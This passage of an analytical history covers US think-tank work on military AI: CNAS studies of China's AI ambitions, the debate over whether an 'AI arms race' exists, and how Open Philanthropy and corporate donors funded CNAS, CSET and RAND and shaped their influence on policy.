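Danzig's case rested partly on rivals with lower safety standards, and China was the rival that CNAS studied most closely. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, used public Chinese-language sources: government plans, press reports, technical papers and articles by military scholars. She found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected AI to change war as deeply as computer networks had. The PLA called this "intelligentised" warfare. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a later paper from Georgetown's CSET, describes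 it as the third phase of military modernisation in Chinese doctrine, after mechanisation and the adoption of information technology.

Since the 1990s the PLA had looked for weapons that would strike weak points in American forces. Kania expected it to keep doing so, for example with swarms of drones that could overwhelm an aircraft carrier's defences. But she thought the PLA now hoped to overtake the United States, helped by a national policy of "military-civil fusion" that gives the armed forces access to companies' technology. Some Chinese military thinkers predicted a "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat would move too fast for human thought. Kania judged that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take people out of the loop.

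Kania wrote that China's most advanced research still lagged behind that of the United States and that China was short of skilled people. LinkedIn data showed 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China, but the site was much less popular in China, so the data probably exaggerated the gap. Kania urged Washington to fund research, attract foreign talent and limit harmful transfers of technology. She also urged it to prepare for a future without a technological lead and to look for ways to reduce the danger to stability.

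Gregory Allen of CNAS relied more on direct contact, attending conferences in China and speaking to officials and company executives for a report published in February 2019. He too found that Chinese leaders regarded AI as essential to military and economic power. He heard Chinese officials worry about an arms race, and he described a Chinese AI industry that depended on foreign chips and lacked top researchers.

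Such sources reveal ambitions much better than abilities. A general who predicts a revolution may be describing an existing programme or seeking money for a new one. Kania warned that PLA officers might disagree among themselves and that the PLA seemed to have no formal AI strategy. In *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation*, Kania (2018) added that military-civil fusion faced "considerable challenges". In the Brookings paper *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) noted that the weapons China advertised as autonomous built on its existing drones and missiles, and that their sophistication was hard to judge. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) found that nobody could yet accurately measure how far the PLA had brought AI into its forces.

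The Chinese strategy that American analysts described was partly a response to American strategy. Kania found that the PLA had studied US military projects carefully, and some CNAS researchers believed that China's national plan borrowed from reports the Obama White House issued in 2016.

### Who gains from a technology like electricity

Horowitz asked how much a Chinese lead in AI would matter, and gave his answer in *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (CNAS, 2018), written with Allen, Kania and Scharre. The paper compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which changed nearly every industry and every branch of the armed forces, rather than to a single weapon such as a nuclear bomb.

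A country that invents a general-purpose technology like AI seldom keeps it to itself. Stealth aircraft gave the United States an advantage that lasted a generation because stealth is hard to copy and has only military uses. AI that recognises images has a large civilian market, so companies everywhere will develop it and armies will soon have it too. Software that manages a battle has few civilian buyers, so a country could keep a lead in it for longer.

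The most important advantage may go to whoever uses AI best. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy, which led the world in battleships, treated the carrier as a platform for spotter planes. The United States and Japan realised it was a floating airfield. The CNAS report also expected small, rich countries such as Israel and Singapore to gain a great deal, because AI lets them replace scarce workers with capital.

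Computing power complicates the comparison with electricity. Training an advanced system takes expensive chips, but running a trained one takes far less computing power, and researchers often post their models online for anyone to download. A few countries might therefore build the best systems while many others use them.

The report's 11 recommendations included a national strategy, more research funding, easier immigration for AI experts, spending on safety, and a programme to track AI progress abroad. The researchers also wanted to restrict exports of sensitive technology, and warned that the United States might react only after China had gained a "decisive edge". This warning is hard to reconcile with the comparison to electricity, since a technology that spreads easily gives few countries a decisive edge. The warning makes more sense if the edge comes from chips, or from armed forces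 that change faster than their rivals.

The report listed cooperation between government and companies as a source of national power in which China had the advantage. The United States has continued to struggle with such cooperation. In 2026 it labeled Anthropic, one of its leading AI companies, a supply chain risk, which was meant to keep the company out of government work.

At CSIS, Hunter and colleagues were also more interested in adoption than invention. They argued that enthusiasm for AI had hidden the need for an "AI ecosystem", which includes skilled staff, data, managers who understand the technology, systems secure and reliable enough to trust, and suitable investment and policy. Success in one field often does not carry over even to a closely related one, so a military cannot simply buy what works for a technology company. They wanted the government to fund difficult research that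 brings companies no quick profit, and to develop ways to test whether AI is reliable enough for critical uses.

Brookings focused less on the military side. In their April 2018 survey, West and Allen proposed a federal advisory committee on AI, more public money for unclassified research, better access to data for researchers, and continued human oversight of AI systems. John Allen had already written about "hyperwar", his term for combat too fast for human decisions. The concept resembles the Chinese idea of a battlefield singularity. Also in 2018, their colleague Michael O'Hanlon forecast that over the next two decades military technology would change fastest in computing and robotics.

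The case for these proposals does not depend on China winning, because better testing, skilled staff and usable data would help the US military whatever the PLA did. The comparison with China mainly added urgency, most often expressed as talk of an arms race.

### The dispute over an "AI arms race"

Opponents of autonomous weapons used the phrase "arms race" early. The scientists who signed a 2015 open letter warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with such weapons. Journalists and officials soon applied the term to military AI in general. In April 2018 the World Economic Forum (2018) introduced RAND's nuclear paper by announcing "a new arms race" among the nuclear powers, though Geist and Lohn had written in the paper only that AI might cause one. The same month Michael Griffin, the Pentagon's head of research, said there might be a race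 but that the United States was "not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, who ran Air Force purchasing, was warning about a "digital arms race with China".

Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of military AI, objected in 2019 that the phrase "arms race" misdescribed how countries were competing. Paul Scharre wrote in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger was the belief that a race was under way, because it could lead every country to rush to deploy unsafe systems.

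Scharre made the full case two years later in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, under which an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals at once. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race.

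Wallace's test concerns growth, which Scharre's figure cannot show because it covers only one year. The Congressional Research Service's figure of about $600 million for 2016 covers different things, but it suggests rapid growth from a low starting point. Scharre also gave no figure for China. His conclusion is sound for military budgets as a whole, because AI spending was too small to affect them, but it is weaker for AI spending alone.

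He thought the competition was risky even without an arms race, and called it a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others less secure. If one side automates to act faster, the other may have to do the same, until neither has much control over the fighting. This argument extends his earlier idea of a flash war from a single incident to the way armed forces develop over years.

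Scharre also feared the "race to the bottom" on safety that CNAS had listed in its 2017 research agenda. His main example was the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, so the case shows that a military will cut corners on testing, but not that rivalry makes the problem worse.

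Scharre wanted the Pentagon to improve its own testing first, and then to encourage other countries to do the same by being open about its methods and holding talks with rivals. He also asked officials to stop talking about an arms race.

Since 2021, budgets have moved closer to Wallace's threshold for an arms race. The US administration requested just over $1 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2026, an increase of about 13 percent before inflation. The request listed autonomous systems separately for the first time, at $13.4 billion. China announced an increase of 7.2 percent for 2025. These figures fall short of Wallace's definition, which requires abnormal growth on both sides. AI accounts for only a small part of the spending, with autonomous systems making up little more than 1 percent of the American total.

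The danger that worried Scharre more is harder to check against budgets. If outsiders cannot measure what the PLA has fielded, as Nouwens found, they also cannot tell how well it tests its systems. American officials who suspect China of cutting corners to get ahead therefore have little evidence that could prove them wrong.

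## Money, people and the opening of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In 2014 the MacArthur Foundation, a Chicago charity, gave CNAS $100,000 over two years for the Ethical Autonomy project, the institute's first work on autonomous weapons. The project aimed to "inform and shape the debate" on such weapons, including how governments might regulate them, according to *Center for a New American Security*, the foundation's list of its grants to CNAS. The foundation cared more about nuclear weapons, and in 2018 it gave CNAS $1.3 million for work on proliferation. In 2019 a different foundation spent $55 million to open an institute for AI and security at Georgetown University.

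### Foundations and companies

That foundation was Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them consider advanced AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

In August 2017 Open Philanthropy gave CNAS $260,000 for Richard Danzig's work on technological risk. Danzig had already drafted the manuscript that became *Technology Roulette*, and the grant let him revise and publish it, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy said it agreed with many of his concerns and thought his experience made him a good person to spread them. A second grant of $400,352 in September 2018 let him keep briefing American officials and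 present his argument to security leaders abroad, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*.

Danzig had reached his conclusions before Open Philanthropy paid him anything, so its funding can't have been the reason for them. The foundation liked his argument and paid for more officials to hear it. It also gave CNAS $116,744 for Scharre's projects on AI and security, and later about $5 million over three years for work on AI policy.

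Companies paid for some research too. Thales, a French maker of defence electronics, hired CSIS to study AI and national security, which led to the report by Hunter and colleagues. Thales called the report independent, and the recommendations do not consistently favour the company. CSIS advised Washington to work first with partner countries that share its objectives and equipment, which would suit a French supplier. It also advised the government to back small and medium-sized data firms as well as large defence companies, which would help Thales's smaller competitors.

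The CNAS task force had a more direct conflict of interest. One member, Amir Husain, was the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, a Texas company that sold AI to the Pentagon. At the launch in March 2018 he described Project Quantum, which applied AI to decision-making for the Air Force, and mentioned other defence projects he could not discuss. Wendy Anderson, who managed his defence business, had been chief of staff to Ash Carter, a former defence secretary. Husain told reporters that the country was spending $1.2 billion on AI and that he hoped it would spend more.

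Husain was open about this at the briefing, as CNAS's transcript shows. A task force on how the government should adopt AI also needed people who had built AI systems, but his company stood to gain if the government took the advice to buy more. The membership stayed mixed after he spoke, and by August 2021 the list that CNAS (2021) published included employees of OpenAI, Google, Lockheed Martin and the consulting firm Booz Allen.

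### Between government and think tanks

Several of the people who shaped this work moved between government, foundations and institutes, sometimes holding two posts at once.

| Person | Before | At the think tank | Later or alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Work | Deputy defence secretary | Co-chair of the CNAS task force | Vice chair of the National Security Commission on AI |
| Gregory Allen | Harvard study for the intelligence agencies' research arm | CNAS Initiative | The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then CSIS |
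| Michael Horowitz | University of Pennsylvania | CNAS Ethical Autonomy project and task force | Head of a Pentagon office for policy on new military technology |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the intelligence agencies' research arm | Founding director of CSET | The White House, then head of RAND |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy | Director of strategy at CSET | Head of CSET |

Allen and Taniel Chan wrote their Harvard study in 2017 at the request of Matheny, who then ran the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' research arm. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber weapons and biotechnology, and examined how the government had managed each. They proposed three goals for AI policy: keeping the American lead, supporting peaceful uses and limiting catastrophic risk. Allen joined the CNAS Initiative that summer. Less than two years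 later, Matheny was running the Georgetown center, which produced similar studies.

Toner was first an analyst at Open Philanthropy, where she was responsible for examining the case for the first Danzig grant. She then lived in Beijing and studied Chinese AI as an affiliate of Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI. In 2019 she joined CSET, which Open Philanthropy was funding.

Former officials know which advice a department can use and whom to send it to. But when the same people advise several bodies, agreement among those bodies is weaker evidence that the advice is sound. A recommendation shared by CNAS, CSET and a government commission may look like three separate judgments, even if some of the same people contributed to all three.

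### The founding of CSET

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Georgetown announced the centre on 28 February and housed it in its School of Foreign Service. The university called it the country's largest centre for AI and policy.

Matheny, the founding director, argued that on AI "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". He added that technologists and policymakers did not always consider the details of each other's fields. CSET would therefore begin with AI and take up other technologies later.

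He recruited people from both sides of that divide. Dewey Murdick, the director of data science, had been chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas, the lead analyst, had been the main specialist on Chinese science and technology at the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, which works from public material. Ben Buchanan and Michael Sulmeyer knew cybersecurity, and Sulmeyer had also worked on arms control at the Pentagon. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the highest military appeals court. Tessa Baker, who had advised government executives as a consultant, ran operations.

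The plan was to combine Murdick's kind of work with Hannas's, using large datasets and sources in Chinese. Data on research papers, patents or purchases can show what people are actually doing, whereas the plans and articles that CNAS researchers had studied seldom could. In 2025, for example, CSET researchers examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to find out who was supplying the Chinese armed forces with AI (CSET, 2026). A contract shows that an army bought a system but not whether the system works.

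### Why Open Philanthropy paid

Open Philanthropy explained why it funded the center in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected more frequent demands for government action if AI research kept advancing quickly. Regulation or a large funding decision could then do great good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. The foundation therefore paid for advisers who might later recognise the right policies.

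Open Philanthropy also took from *Technology Roulette* the worry that security officials cared too much about technological superiority. It thought some of the most important risks from advanced AI were accidents and "emergent effects", including arms races and first strikes by states afraid of losing their weapons. A single-minded pursuit of superiority could make these risks much worse. Open Philanthropy wanted officials to absorb that concern before AI became more powerful.

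The argument was partly circular. Open Philanthropy cited Danzig's report, which reproduced Matheny's checklist for risky research as a model, and had itself funded the report's outreach. A footnote disclosed the funding. Danzig's argument may still be right, but his report was not an independent check on the foundation's views.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that advice on advanced AI might come too early to be useful, because the risks were still speculative. It also recognised that CSET might do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and so prompting regulation before anyone knew how to regulate well, and that new organisations meet unexpected problems. Its most specific reservation was that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It still called the grant an excellent bet under its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes.

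### CSET after Matheny

Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and Murdick succeeded him. Open Philanthropy had given CSET another $8 million that January, and in August, with Murdick in charge, it added $38.9 million over three years. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the original money had been "basically a risk", while the new grant was a "validation". CSET reported at the time that it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

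Open Philanthropy's money was meant to last through 2025. The Hewlett Foundation became a second funder early on, giving $2 million for a project on cybersecurity and AI, but the centre still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy for most of its first seven years. Losing one large donor would do more damage than losing one of many small ones, but Murdick saw an advantage in the arrangement, because researchers with long-term money could choose important topics instead of delivering short projects to order.

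Toner became interim executive director on 2 September 2025, and CSET now lists her as executive director. For 2026 she planned more research on Chinese and American technology, responsible military use of AI, tools for mapping scientific research, and the security and governance of the most advanced AI. Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote RAND's paper on AI and nuclear war, was by then a senior fellow at the centre.

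### How much of the work reached policy

Think tanks' influence on policy is hard to measure because nobody can see what officials would have decided without them, so institutes tend to point to citations and former staff. In 2021 CSET listed the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence among those that had cited its research. Former employees were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The list appeared in a grant announcement, where the centre had every reason to look influential. Outsiders can at least check the citations, but these show only that officials used the research, not that it changed their decisions.

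Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to recommend to the president and Congress how the country should develop AI for national security. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 15 members, four of whom had close ties to the work at CNAS and CSET. Eric Schmidt, the chair, had given the keynote at CNAS's 2017 summit. Robert Work, the vice chair, and Andrew Moore had led the CNAS task force together. Matheny ran CSET while the commission was at work.

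In 2018 CNAS researchers recommended more federal money for AI research and easier immigration for AI experts. The commission asked for both in its final report of March 2021. These ideas could have reached the commission through Work, but they were not new when CNAS proposed them. The White House's 2016 plan for AI research, from a task force that Matheny co-chaired, had already called for long-term investment, and technology companies had wanted easier visas for years. The commission would probably have made both recommendations without CNAS.

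Safety in the Pentagon's AI strategy is a similar case. The summary the department published on 12 February 2019 made leadership in military ethics and AI safety a priority. CNAS's task force had named safe and lawful use among its aims 11 months earlier. But the Pentagon had required rigorous testing of autonomous weapons since Directive 3000.09 in 2012, and Scharre worked on that policy before he joined a think tank. CSET can't have shaped the strategy, because Georgetown announced the centre 16 days after the summary appeared.

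Horowitz is the clearest case of a CNAS researcher who went on to shape a particular policy. He joined the Pentagon in 2022 and led the office responsible for revising Directive 3000.09. This gave him direct authority over the subject he had studied at CNAS, and he used it mostly to keep an approach that he and Scharre had largely accepted in 2015.

The institutes found it easier to get people to listen. In June 2019, less than four months after CSET's launch, Toner testified on Chinese AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Elsa Kania of CNAS and Jeffrey Ding, who later wrote *Machine Failing*, also testified. There were so few specialists on Chinese AI that a new centre could reach Congress almost at once, which supports Matheny's claim that analysis was in short supply.

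### The dispute over donors

Criticism of this funding grew after ChatGPT made AI a major subject in Congress. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Fortune (2023) summarised the report as a story of covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from the harms AI was already causing to its long-term risks. The same week, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new AI policy groups with links to effective altruism, some of which wanted limits on the most advanced models.

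In December, according to VentureBeat, Politico reported that researchers at RAND, which Matheny now led, had been important in shaping the requirements in President Biden's executive order on AI. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Some support of this kind let Matheny choose the projects. According to Open Philanthropy, he divided one gift of $10.5 million among a training programme in technology policy, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and a research fund.

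RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that the organisation exists to study important topics and share its research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). This fairly describes what a think tank does, but it does not answer the complaint, which was about who decides which topics count as important. Open Philanthropy had said openly in 2019 that it wanted policymakers to worry more about accidents and emergent effects.

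"Covert" is a poor description of the think tank grants, because Open Philanthropy published the amounts, usually gave its reasons, and in CSET's case also listed its doubts. But publishing this on a foundation's website only partly addresses the concern about secrecy, since someone advised by a fellow in a Senate office may still not know who pays the fellow.

The charge that donors had links to AI companies is stronger. VentureBeat noted that Holden Karnofsky, long a leader of Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and had been on OpenAI's board until 2021. Toner joined that board in 2021 and served until November 2023 while working at CSET. People with such ties might favour rules that suit the companies they know, or they might understand the technology better than other advisers. Disclosure matters because outsiders can't easily tell which is true.

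CSET's output suggests that Open Philanthropy, its funder, had more influence over who got the chance to advise Washington than over what they said. The centre published a series of papers on AI safety and a brief on AI accidents, in keeping with Open Philanthropy's concerns. But it also became known for research on chips and Chinese technology, and in 2025 it held a symposium called "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", a title unlikely to have come from a donor that feared an obsession with superiority.

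CSET's donors have since changed. According to its 2025 list, Google's charitable arm and Craig Falls, an individual donor, each gave $1 million or more, and Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple and the defence contractor Leidos gave less, and the chipmaker Nvidia and Richard Danzig each gave under $15,000. Open Philanthropy does not appear under either name, but the list covers only gifts made that year, and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants were still meant to support the centre.

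The new donors create more ordinary conflicts of interest. CSET reported that its work on Chinese military suppliers had informed congressional oversight of advanced chip exports to China, a trade in which Nvidia has a large stake. Nvidia's gift of less than $15,000 is unlikely to sway a centre of that size. Google gave far more, and CSET also studies the AI that Google builds.
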